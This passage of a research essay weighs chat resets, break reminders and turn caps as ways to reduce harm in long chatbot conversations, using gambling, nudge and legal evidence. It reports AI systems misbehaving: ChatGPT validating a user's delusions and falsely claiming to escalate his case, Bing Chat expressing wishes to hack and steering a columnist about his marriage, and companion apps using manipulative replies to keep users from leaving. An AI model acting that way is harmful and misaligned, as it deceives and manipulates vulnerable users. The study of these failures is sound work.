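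Of the 22,743 customers who received a message, 161 (0.71%) set a limit within the trial period. Of the 3,817 who received nothing, three did (0.08%). The messages multiplied the odds of setting a limit by about eight, but this amounted to only one extra limit for roughly every 160 people contacted.

Changing the wording made no detectable difference. Sending a notification instead of an email also made no detectable difference after Heirene and Gainsbury adjusted for differences in betting history. Uptake was low partly because customers opened only about 31% of the emails. The rate for email rises to 2% if only the estimated number of customers who opened one are counted.

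These customers were also hard to persuade. Five months earlier, a new rule had required Australian sites to make every customer either set a limit or opt out, and everyone in the trial had already opted out. Heirene and Gainsbury cite British trials with better results, in which messages went to customers whose behavior had triggered the company's risk warnings, and between 3.3% and 4.4% set a limit. The wording again mattered little, but uptake rose when it took fewer clicks to get from the message to the tool.

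Personal contact can also help. In *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*, staff of a Swedish gambling company phoned customers whose gambling looked risky. Most still didn't set a limit afterwards, but 10% did, compared with 5% of a control group.

The timing of the request may matter more than its wording. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2016) includes a laboratory study in which 43 students played a virtual slot machine. Everyone who was asked to set a time limit before playing did so, compared with one of the 23 who weren't asked. The review also covers a real online slot machine that showed players a message after 1,000 spins in a row. The message made players about nine times as likely to stop then, but fewer than 1% did.

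The students had no money or habit at stake, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast fits the reasoning behind deposit limits. Auer and Griffiths explain that gambling can leave people too excited or absorbed to stop. Deposit limits are meant to have them decide beforehand, while they are calm, whereas a user-initiated reset requires the person to decide during the conversation.

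### More limits, but not always less harm

People who set limits tend to gamble less afterwards. In the message trial, customers who set a limit cut their average bet and their losses by more than comparable customers without one, at least if they had been betting small or moderate amounts. Among the heaviest gamblers at Kindred, those with a limit spent less a year later than those without one.

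This doesn't prove that the limits caused the change. Someone who has decided to cut down is more likely to set a limit, and might have cut down without one. Heirene and Gainsbury assigned the messages at random, but the customers decided whether to act on them.

A trial at PAF, a Finnish gambling company, avoids this problem. According to Auer and Griffiths, the researchers randomly chose which new customers would see a prompt to set a limit, then compared the losses of everyone in each group. More of the prompted customers set a limit, but the prompted group lost as much money on average as the other group. Customers could choose any amount, so some may have set limits too high to reduce their losses. Or the prompt may have persuaded mainly people who would not have lost much anyway.

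The same could happen with resets, if a reminder mostly added new chats in harmless conversations.

### A question nobody can skip, and a limit that starts switched on

The Australian rule that sites must ask every customer had a much larger effect than the messages did. At one site, the number of limits set each month rose from 4 to 187 when the rule took effect in May 2019. The rule forced customers to answer the question but didn't give a limit to those who did nothing, so it differs from opt-out organ donation, to which the University of Sydney announcement compares it. Being asked was apparently enough for many people who would never have looked for the setting, although we can't calculate what share of customers set a limit without knowing how many saw the question.

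Over the year, about one in four customers who had set a limit at any of the six sites made it less strict, even though they had to wait two weeks for an increase. Sally Gainsbury, who co-wrote the study, concluded that the delay was not enough of a deterrent.

In 2023, TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day, but a teenager who reached it could enter a code and keep watching. Michigan Public's *Inside the TikTok documents* (2024) describes the company's tests of the limit, based on internal documents in a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or by 1.4%.

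If every teenager had stopped at the limit, the average couldn't have been above 60 minutes. So teenagers did a lot of viewing after reaching the limit, and the code did almost nothing to prevent it. TikTok may not have intended the feature to reduce viewing. According to the documents, a project manager described its purpose as improving public trust through media coverage and wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." A TikTok spokesman said the reporting used misleading quotes and outdated documents taken out of context.

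### Why people usually keep a default

The TikTok result is surprising because defaults, the options people get by doing nothing, are thought to strongly affect what people end up with. In countries where people are organ donors unless they opt out, over 90% are registered, while the share is often much lower where they must opt in. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. In studies of yes-or-no choices, making an option the default increased the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points.

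They discuss three explanations for this effect:

- **Effort.** Keeping the default is easier than changing it, and people may not bother to compare the alternatives if it seems good enough.
- **Implied advice.** People take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it, so it works less well when they distrust that person or company.
- **Loss aversion.** People treat the default as something they already have. Giving it up feels like a loss, and losses weigh more heavily than equal gains.

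To test these explanations, two trained coders read each study and scored how strongly its design was likely to involve each one. Defaults worked better when they implied advice or seemed to be the status quo. Effort made no measurable difference, but Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against concluding that it is unimportant, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments do vary this. Chile at first let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarized statement.

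Results also differed greatly from study to study. Of the 58, ten found no clear effect and two found that the default backfired.

### How much of the published effect is real?

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 results from 212 publications on nudges and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. An effect of that size would be respectable for a change as cheap as rewording a form.

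However, journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published results will be too high. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the same data with a method that estimates how many unsuccessful studies are missing.

| Type of nudge | Average effect as published | After correction |
|---|---|---|
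| All types | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Information, such as a message or label | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as a reminder | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Structure, such as a default | 0.58 | 0.12 |

For information nudges, the data were about 34 times as likely if the average effect was zero as if it wasn't. For structural nudges, the evidence was evenly balanced between a zero and a nonzero average effect, and the corrected effect could plausibly lie anywhere between zero and 0.43. Jachimowicz and colleagues had found no sign that publication bias inflated the effect of defaults. If anything, their check suggested that some large effects were missing. So defaults have better support than messages, but the size of their effect is uncertain.

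*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), another reply to Mertens and colleagues, also found a corrected average close to zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes what these averages mean. Both corrections assume that the true effects of different nudges are spread symmetrically around their average, as in a bell curve. Since 91% of the published results are positive, a curve centered near zero implies that researchers have left many negative results unpublished. But if most nudges do very little and a few do a lot, there may be few missing results. The published data fit both accounts. Even with the corrections, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 under one and 0.44 under the other.

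This is a fair defense of nudging as a field, but it doesn't help a company with an untested idea, because the company can't know in advance whether its nudge will work. The averages also combine very different things. One of the largest effects in the data came from a cafeteria where customers ate more on days when it served bigger portions. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #2* that such averages are often meaningless.

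*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) is a better guide to what a company might achieve, because it includes every trial, published or not, run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. These 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge increased the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

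Correcting for publication bias also shrinks the estimated effects of methods other than nudges. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and other methods. The correction reduced the average effect size from 0.173 to 0.063.

According to a recent review, *Emotion Beyond Bias*, whether a nudge works depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favors. Whether they decide quickly or carefully, and whether anyone tells them about the nudge, makes little difference. This is a serious problem for TikTok's limit, since a teenager who has just watched for an hour presumably wants to watch more.

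### What overriding a default has to cost

A simple model shows why the same kind of default can be strong in one setting and weak in another. Suppose a person overrides a protective default when

v > k + s

where v is how much they want to continue, k is the friction (the effort or delay involved in getting past the protection), and s is the combined pull of implied advice and loss aversion. Many people have no strong feelings about organ donation on the day they renew an identity card, so v is small and a single box to tick is enough to keep them where they are. At the 60-minute mark on TikTok, v is large, and typing a code costs next to nothing.

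If v is spread evenly between 0 and 10 across 1,000 people and k + s is 1, the default stops the 100 who care least about continuing. Raising k + s to 5 stops 500, but still none of those who most want to continue. If k and s are both zero, the default stops nobody who wants to continue. A default can therefore protect people only if something deters them from overriding it, and implied advice is unlikely to be enough for people who strongly want to continue.

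A small obstacle can be enough when people are unsure whether they want to go ahead. The app "one sec" makes people wait a few seconds when they open an app they want to use less, then asks whether they still want to open it. Grüning and colleagues (2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. They backed out 36% of the time, and by the sixth week they were trying to open the apps 37% less often than in the first. In a separate experiment, the option to back out had a larger effect than the delay. These results are far better than TikTok's, but everyone in the field study had already decided to cut down and had installed the app to help them do it.

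People also heed some interruptions they didn't ask for. Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million security warnings in two web browsers. Users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious and fraudulent sites and about a quarter of Chrome's. They ignored a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections and 70% of Chrome's. Firefox required more clicks to continue, which may explain part of the difference, but it also showed fewer repeat warnings because it remembered sites a user had already approved. In any case, a malware warning identifies a specific danger, and most people have no attachment to the page it blocks.

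Social pressure can also keep people from abandoning a protection they chose. Riley and colleagues describe a program in which gamblers banned themselves from certain venues. About a third broke the ban, and those who kept to it did so mainly because they feared the embarrassment of getting caught. Chat users lack this deterrent because nobody sees them return to an old chat.

### Would a reset do any better?

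In a chat, the default is to continue. Typing the next message takes less effort than opening a new chat and explaining everything again. The open text box gives no sign that stopping might be wise. Users who start over also lose the conversation they already have. All three explanations for why defaults are powerful therefore predict that people will stay in the same chat.

A provider could reverse this by opening a new chat whenever someone comes back, while keeping the old one available. ChatGPT's website already opens with an empty chat, but the households that Shi and colleagues studied often went back to old conversations, since doing so takes one click on the sidebar. The default has no effect on someone who never leaves the conversation, which may well be how the longest ones arise.

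The habit of resetting is also unlikely to spread by itself, because users can't easily see what a reset has achieved. Someone who opens a new chat in time never reads the harmful reply they would otherwise have received, so they notice only that the model no longer has the earlier conversation. The benefit of a gambling limit is easier to see, because a gambler who keeps to it has money left at the end of the month.

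The people in most danger may want a reset least, like the delusional users who rebuilt their chatbot in each new chat. Some heavy gamblers did take time-outs, which suggests that this isn't always true, but gambling losses are painful and show up in a bank account. For someone who thinks the chatbot is a conscious friend, v in the model above is very large, and advice from the company could backfire if they suspect the company of trying to silence that friend. Uptake will probably be highest for the mildest problems, where users are annoyed and have nothing to lose by resetting.

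A reset would be closer to a deposit limit if users could decide in advance, while calm, that the app should start a new chat every morning or after a certain number of turns. One decision would then cover many later conversations, including those in which the user is in no state to make it. People may not mind being asked to set such a rule. In Auer and Griffiths's survey of players who had been required to choose a personal limit when they registered, 54% of those who gave a reason for their limit said it helped them control their spending, and 24% said they had chosen one only because they had to. But the app would still need to stop people from canceling the rule when it applied, and the Australian experience suggests that even a two-week wait wouldn't stop all of them.

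The gambling figures allow a rough guess at how much risk resets would prevent if users had to remember to press a button. Suppose, as in the hypothetical example at the start, that a reset removes 80% of the risk and a quarter of that comes back. If users reset 1.31% of risky conversations in time, they would prevent about 0.8% of the total risk. If they reset 17%, the top of Heirene and Wohl's range, they would prevent about 10%. Even 17% is probably too high, because a gambler only has to set a deposit limit once, while a chat user has to recognize the danger again in every conversation.

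## Do break reminders in chatbots change what users do?

Users who don't think of stopping may still stop if the app suggests it. Some chatbots now interrupt long sessions with a reminder, and eleven US states have passed laws requiring reminders in companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's reminder without saying how many people take the break, so its effect is hard to judge. Taking a break also doesn't reset the context if the user returns to the same chat.

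### What the reminders look like

ChatGPT has had break reminders since August 4, 2025. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up that tells users they have been chatting for a while and asks whether this is a good time for a break. Its two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither offers a new chat. The pop-up appears during "long sessions", but OpenAI doesn't say how many minutes or messages that means.

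OpenAI promised to keep adjusting the reminders so that they "feel natural and helpful". A reminder that feels natural suits someone writing an essay, but it may also be easy to dismiss. The company said it cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, and that it looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. A person in a delusional spiral may well return every day, so their use could be counted as a success.

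Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, notifies all users once they have been chatting for an hour, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. The Inquirer reported that the company announced this notice in December 2024, after lawsuits claimed its chatbot was causing teenagers to harm themselves and others. The notice is about time, so it gives users no reason to think a new chat would be safer.

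A provider could instead warn users that the model becomes less reliable in long conversations. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues in Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense* that not telling them is a design choice. But she also sees little evidence that labeling a product as potentially harmful deters people from using it. A warning about a specific conversation might work better than a general label, especially if it included a button to start a new chat, because users could act on it without giving up the product.

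A break reminder works as a reset only if it appears before the harm, the user stops, and the user starts a new chat when they return. Suppose the reminder appears in time in 60% of risky conversations, 10% of those users stop, and half of them start a new chat when they return. The reminder then resets only 3% of risky conversations. The 10% is a guess and may be too high, since fewer than 1% of online slot machine players stopped when they saw a message after 1,000 spins.

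### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, was the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must by default show a clear notice at least every three hours of continuing interaction. The notice must remind the user to take a break (LegiScan, *Bill Text*) and state that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human (California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis). An earlier draft would have given every user a notice that the chatbot is artificial, at the start and then every three hours (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis).

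New York's rule covers users of all ages but doesn't require any mention of a break. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires a companion chatbot to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The chatbot must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* compares how often each state requires a reminder that the user is talking to AI:

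| Required reminder | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults, every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Oregon's notice to minors, like California's, must suggest a break, while Washington's more frequent notice doesn't have to, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. The states also differ on when a company must treat a user as a minor. California's rule applies only if the company actually knows the user's age, so a teenager who lies convincingly may never see the reminder. Oregon's applies if the company has reason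 to believe the user is a minor. Washington's requires actual knowledge but also covers chatbots directed to children.

New York's rule and California's reminder provision require only a notice, so a company can comply with either while leaving the whole conversation in the model's context. Published comparisons of the other states' reminder rules also describe notices, not resets.

It is also unclear which products these laws cover. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) limits the rule to systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. ChatGPT remembers its users and many of them confide in it, but OpenAI could argue that it built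 ChatGPT as a general assistant. *Definitions* also doesn't specify when an interaction stops "continuing", so a company might restart the three-hour count after a short pause.

Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, defends the notice in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He argues that people who know they are talking to an AI still start to treat it as human, and that an interruption can disrupt their growing attachment. This is plausible for someone who is starting to see the chatbot as a friend. But the chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs often suggested they were conscious machines, and a user who believes this already agrees that the chatbot isn't human, so the notice doesn't contradict the delusion.

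### How late is three hours?

Suppose a user and a chatbot complete one turn every two minutes. An hourly reminder would first appear around turn 30, and a three-hour reminder around turn 90. In Salmani and Lewis's adversarial tests, most of the decline in safety had happened by the sixth reply, or after about 12 minutes at this pace.

Straight Arrow describes another study, in which chatbots talked with users who showed symptoms of mental illness. The chatbots failed 88% of the time on average, after about nine turns. The study counted definitive promises such as "you are definitely fine" as failures, so many of these replies were probably less dangerous than encouraging suicide. At the same pace, nine turns would take about 18 minutes, long before any of the required reminders.

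Delusions can take much longer to build. Someone who spends weeks on an imaginary discovery would see the first reminder near the beginning and many more after it. The reminder would arrive in time, but it would be difficult to get the person to act on it.

### Allan Brooks and the million-word chat

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the fate of the world rested on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. The delusion lasted around three weeks, so if all 300 hours fell within that period, he chatted for an average of about 14 hours a day.

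Steven Adler, who previously worked on safety at OpenAI, analyzed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). ChatGPT told Brooks that signals from his future self were evidence that he couldn't die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the National Security Agency about security flaws he had supposedly found.

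ChatGPT had no break reminders at the time. If it had shown one every three hours, Brooks would have seen up to 100. If each of 100 reminders had an independent 1% chance of making him stop, the chance that at least one would work would be about 63%. But the chances would not be independent, because people get used to a message they have dismissed many times. Brooks also thought he was saving the world, so he would have had a strong reason to press "Keep chatting".

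Brooks eventually escaped the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Gemini's context contained only what Brooks chose to tell it, so in that respect consulting it was like a context reset. But Gemini was also a different model, so we can't tell whether a new chat with ChatGPT would have had the same effect. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the case was worse because ChatGPT's model agreed with him so readily. Starting a new chat would not have changed that tendency.

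Nolan reports that Adler recommends companies gently nudge users to end long sessions and start new ones. This is better targeted than a break because a new session would remove weeks of mutual encouragement from the context. ChatGPT's memory could still have brought the formula into the new chat, so the nudge would work best if it opened an unpersonalized temporary chat. It might also suggest that users ask whether the idea holds up without saying it is theirs.

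The content of the chat, rather than a clock, could trigger such a nudge. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. He told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but that their signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety system. If a flag like this triggered the nudge, Brooks could have seen it when ChatGPT began to endorse his discovery, while a programmer three hours into a session would not see it. The message could also name the problem, as the more successful browser warnings do. The classifier would sometimes be wrong, and a user with a sound but unusual idea might resent the suggestion, but opening a new chat would take little effort.

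The end of Brooks's chat suggests that the warning should not come from the model. When he realized what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it was escalating the case, and repeated this when he asked whether it was true, although it had no ability to do so. If a user sees a warning and asks the chatbot whether to take it seriously, the answer will be shaped by the same context that caused the problem. A pop-up from the app, with a button that opens a new chat, would avoid this.

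Adler also recommends better staffing of support teams. When Brooks told OpenAI about severe psychological harm, the first personal reply he got explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it had stored. *AI craziness mitigation efforts* (Mowshowitz, 2025) also lists Adler's advice to raise the threshold for follow-up questions. If ChatGPT ended fewer replies with a question, users would have more natural places to stop. Luria makes a similar suggestion, and warns that constant offers of more help can lead people into "rabbit holes".

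OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since made improvements, including encouraging breaks during long sessions. Encouraging a break differs from the nudge toward a new chat that Adler proposed.

### Could a reminder make things worse?

A lonely user might take a suggestion to stop as a rejection. Some participants in Moore and colleagues' study feared that their chatbot would be erased, and they could see a prompt to start over as a threat. A reminder could also appear just after someone has mentioned suicide, when they should not get a cheerful question about taking a break. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say whether ChatGPT withholds the prompt in a crisis.

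Sudden changes in a companion's behavior can hurt users. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) recall in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that users reported reactions like grief when the companion app Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature. This is weak evidence against break reminders, because losing part of a relationship is far more drastic than seeing a pop-up.

Anthropic has tried reminding the model instead of the user, by adding instructions to Claude's context during long chats. According to UX Magazine's *The long conversation problem*, a hostile account, the instructions told Claude to stop calling the user's ideas interesting, look for flaws in the user's thinking and scan for mental health symptoms. Users could read the instructions in Claude's displayed reasoning, so someone who thought of Claude as a friendly collaborator could see that Anthropic had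 told it to be suspicious of them.

Inserted text can make a model safer, as the results with the claude.ai system prompt suggest, but it leaves the earlier turns in place. Mowshowitz argues that such insertions destroy trust. He thinks Anthropic should end the chat if it is suspicious enough of a user's intentions to be uncomfortable, and that this inconveniences an innocent user less now that Claude can search past chats. Search would also make it easier to bring the old conversation into the new one.

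### Replies that keep people from leaving

Even if a user decides to leave after a reminder, the chatbot's next message may persuade them to stay. De Freitas and colleagues tested how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They ran 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a stock farewell. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was an attempt to manipulate the user into staying.

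Manipulation appeared in 59% of replies to farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, the wellness-focused Flourish, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The abstract calls these "real farewells", but they were staged for the study on real apps. The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they don't depend on a long relationship with the user.

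De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
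|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.23 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the polite one, but even the most effective added less than a minute and a half on average. Curiosity explained why the hint kept people longer, and anger explained some of the extra messages, for instance when people wrote back to object. Enjoyment didn't explain the difference. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely.

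The participants were paid, had no history with the chatbot, and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for months may find it harder to leave. A final experiment found that the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app, so companies have a commercial reason to avoid these tactics.

The earlier draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their companion chatbots from encouraging more use. Oregon's and Washington's new laws do cover engagement optimization, according to Gluck.

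A goodbye could also be a good time to offer a reset. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of chat logs for phrases such as "gtg" and "talk to you later", and found them in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half in some of the longest conversations, which may most need clearing. A person who is already leaving gives up much less by agreeing to start fresh next time than someone a pop-up interrupts mid-thought. The app could reply with a plain goodbye and offer to open a new chat on the next visit.

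## What happens when a limit is forced on the user?

A provider that doesn't want to rely on reminders can end the conversation. In February 2023, Microsoft limited every conversation with its new chatbot, Bing Chat, to five turns, after which users had to clear the context to continue. Microsoft's announcements included no figures on whether the limit improved the chatbot's behavior. The best evidence on forced interruption comes from gambling sites that lock players out for a few minutes after an hour of play. Longer lockouts kept players away for longer, but the players who returned bet about as much as those who had shorter lockouts.

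### Bing Chat's five turns

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group of testers in early February 2023, and some soon had very strange conversations. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes two. In one, the chatbot reportedly told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to hack into computers and spread misinformation. It also said it loved him and tried to convince him that he was unhappy in his marriage. In the other, it insisted that the year was still 2022 and told the user, "You have been wrong, confused, and rude."

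After the first week, Microsoft wrote that such problems arose in sessions of 15 or more questions. A very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Clearing the context should help with both, at least until the user adopts the same tone again. Microsoft at first considered letting users do this themselves, with a tool to refresh the context or start from scratch. On February 17, Fortune (2023) reported that the company was experimenting with letting users restart conversations.

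That same day, Microsoft made the reset compulsory, limiting users to five turns per chat and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and the user had to click a broom icon to clear the context.

Microsoft justified the cap with usage data showing that the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. The cap would therefore probably inconvenience few people, but this data doesn't show that the chats it cut short were going wrong. The cap also stopped chats that would have run 6 to 14 turns. Microsoft gave no figure for these, and it had reported trouble only in chats of 15 or more questions.

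Microsoft began to loosen the cap within days. It wrote that many testers wanted longer chats back and admitted that its internal testing would not typically have found such long sessions.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per chat | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| Five days later | 6 | 60 |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 |
| By March 7 | 8 | 120 |
| Shortly before March 13 | 10 | 120 |
| March 13 | 15 | 150 |
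| Later in March | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* reported the first increase in Bing's limit on turns per session. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023) reported the rise to eight turns, though the limit mistakenly went back to six for a day. Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session* reported the rise to ten. Less than four weeks after the original cap, Neowin (2023) reported a rise to 15, which again let chats reach the length at which Microsoft had seen trouble. The cap was still compulsory at 20 turns. According to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, Bing would not answer again until the user clicked the broom icon.

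The daily allowance always covered at least ten full chats, so a persistent user could start again many times. Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) dates the last increase to June 1. That increase also reversed some of the earlier resets, because users could return to conversations that had reached the old limit and continue them, according to Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes*.

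Bing Chat later became Copilot, and the cap seems to have disappeared by late 2024. Chobitsu (2024), in a Microsoft help forum post titled *Copilot*, mentions a recent update that removed the limit on messages per conversation. Chobitsu had since exchanged about 10,000 messages in a single chat, partly to build a persona for Copilot, before the chat began returning only errors.

Copilot's current limits restrict how much people use the service, not the length of a conversation. Microsoft's *Introduction to AI credits and limits*, updated in October 2026, lists the chat allowance on all four personal and family subscription plans as "Extensive usage" and gives no number of turns. Microsoft says free users who reach a limit can pay for more or come back later. Neither option clears the context, and a limit that people can pay to raise is unlikely to be there for their safety.

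The workplace version can still end a conversation. *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat*, a discussion on a Microsoft community forum, is named after the message users see. A contributor there estimates that the limit is roughly 80 to 120 messages, but Microsoft doesn't publish it. In February 2026, another user asked for a warning three to five turns before the end, so that people could prepare a summary for the next chat. Microsoft had added a counter to Bing Chat in 2023 because users found the cap hard to anticipate.

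### What nobody measured

Microsoft's five-turn cap must have prevented some bad replies, because a chat that ends at turn 5 can't produce one at turn 15. In Salmani and Lewis's adversarial tests, most of the decline had happened by the sixth reply, and the cap ended chats just before that point. But users could open a new chat at once and provoke the model again. Measuring the cap's effect would require the rates of disturbing replies before and after it, and Microsoft's announcements don't give either.

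The closest thing to an evaluation in the public record is a remark by Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, who wrote in March that the limit of eight turns "seems to be holding up fine". But Microsoft was also changing the product in other ways, so if disturbing replies became rarer, the cap may not have been the reason. While the limit was six turns, Microsoft introduced a setting that let users choose between precise, balanced and creative answers, and it said it was improving the preview daily.

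Microsoft could have tested the cap by randomly limiting some testers to 5 turns per chat and others to 15 or 30, then comparing the number of disturbing replies per person in each group. Counting disturbing replies per chat would make the cap look better simply because each chat is shorter, even though someone who spreads 30 turns over six chats has six chances to start a bad conversation.

### Locking gamblers out

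Norway's state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, ran this kind of experiment with compulsory breaks. It already required a 90-second break after about an hour of continuous gambling on its website. In *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021) tested longer breaks between April 17 and May 21, 2020. They randomly assigned each player to a break of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes, which stayed the same length throughout. A pop-up counted down the time, and players could not get around the block by opening a second session.

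The 21,129 players went through 156,989 breaks. Hopfgartner and colleagues kept about 60% of the players in a control group with the usual pop-up because they were wary of unforeseen effects from longer breaks. The other pop-ups also had a logout button. The researchers measured how long each player waited to bet again after the break, and compared the amount bet in the first hour back with the amount bet in the hour before the break.

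| Compulsory break | Median further wait | A quarter waited at least | Median change in amount bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds, usual pop-up | 0.5 minutes | 2.2 minutes | −20.4% |
| 90 seconds, logout button | 0.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes | −19.2% |
| 5 minutes, logout button | 1.6 minutes | 9.1 minutes | −19.1% |
| 15 minutes, logout button | 6.5 minutes | 39.9 minutes | −17.3% |

After the longest break, players typically stayed away for another six and a half minutes, and a quarter stayed away for at least 40 minutes. After half of the 90-second breaks, the player was betting again within about half a minute. Because the company assigned break lengths at random, we can be fairly confident that the longer break caused the longer absence.

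The last column is less encouraging. Players bet about a fifth less after every kind of break, and the length of the break made no significant difference. The drop probably occurred because an hour of unbroken gambling is unusually heavy and the next hour tends to be more ordinary. The experiment also can't show how a break compares with no break, since even the control group had to stop for 90 seconds.

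Some pop-ups told players how much they had bet, won and lost that day, and this had no detectable effect on how long they stayed away. Another group saw the same information in a 90-second pop-up with no countdown. Their median wait was one minute, perhaps because players were more likely to leave when they didn't know how long the break would last.

In *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023) examined the same experiment over a longer period. Of the 23,234 players who had at least one break between March and July 2020, they analyzed the 12,510 who had one both before and during the experiment. They grouped these players by how quickly they had gone back to gambling before the experiment began.

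The 15-minute break increased waiting time by 1,863% for the "hurried" half of players and by 966% for the "unhurried" half. The researchers conclude that the longer breaks worked better on hurried players, who they assume may have more problematic habits. But hurried players had typically been returning after about 10 seconds, so their wait would increase to only a little over three minutes, while the unhurried players' wait would increase from 84 seconds to about 15 minutes. This is a rough calculation from medians, but it suggests that the people most eager to continue still came back very soon.

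Most of the effect disappeared once everyone went back to 90-second breaks. Only players who had gone through more than nine of the 15-minute breaks still waited noticeably longer, by 60% to 66%. About 97% of players in every group were still gambling with the company after the experiment. Hopfgartner and colleagues interpret this as acceptance of the longer breaks, although players may have stayed without liking them.

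### Can a forced break backfire?

Two earlier studies suggested that it could. In *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, Auer and Griffiths (2022) describe a laboratory experiment in which 141 students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes. The students were then made to wait eight minutes, three minutes or not at all, and those who waited longer reported stronger cravings to gamble. But no money was at stake, and the session was short.

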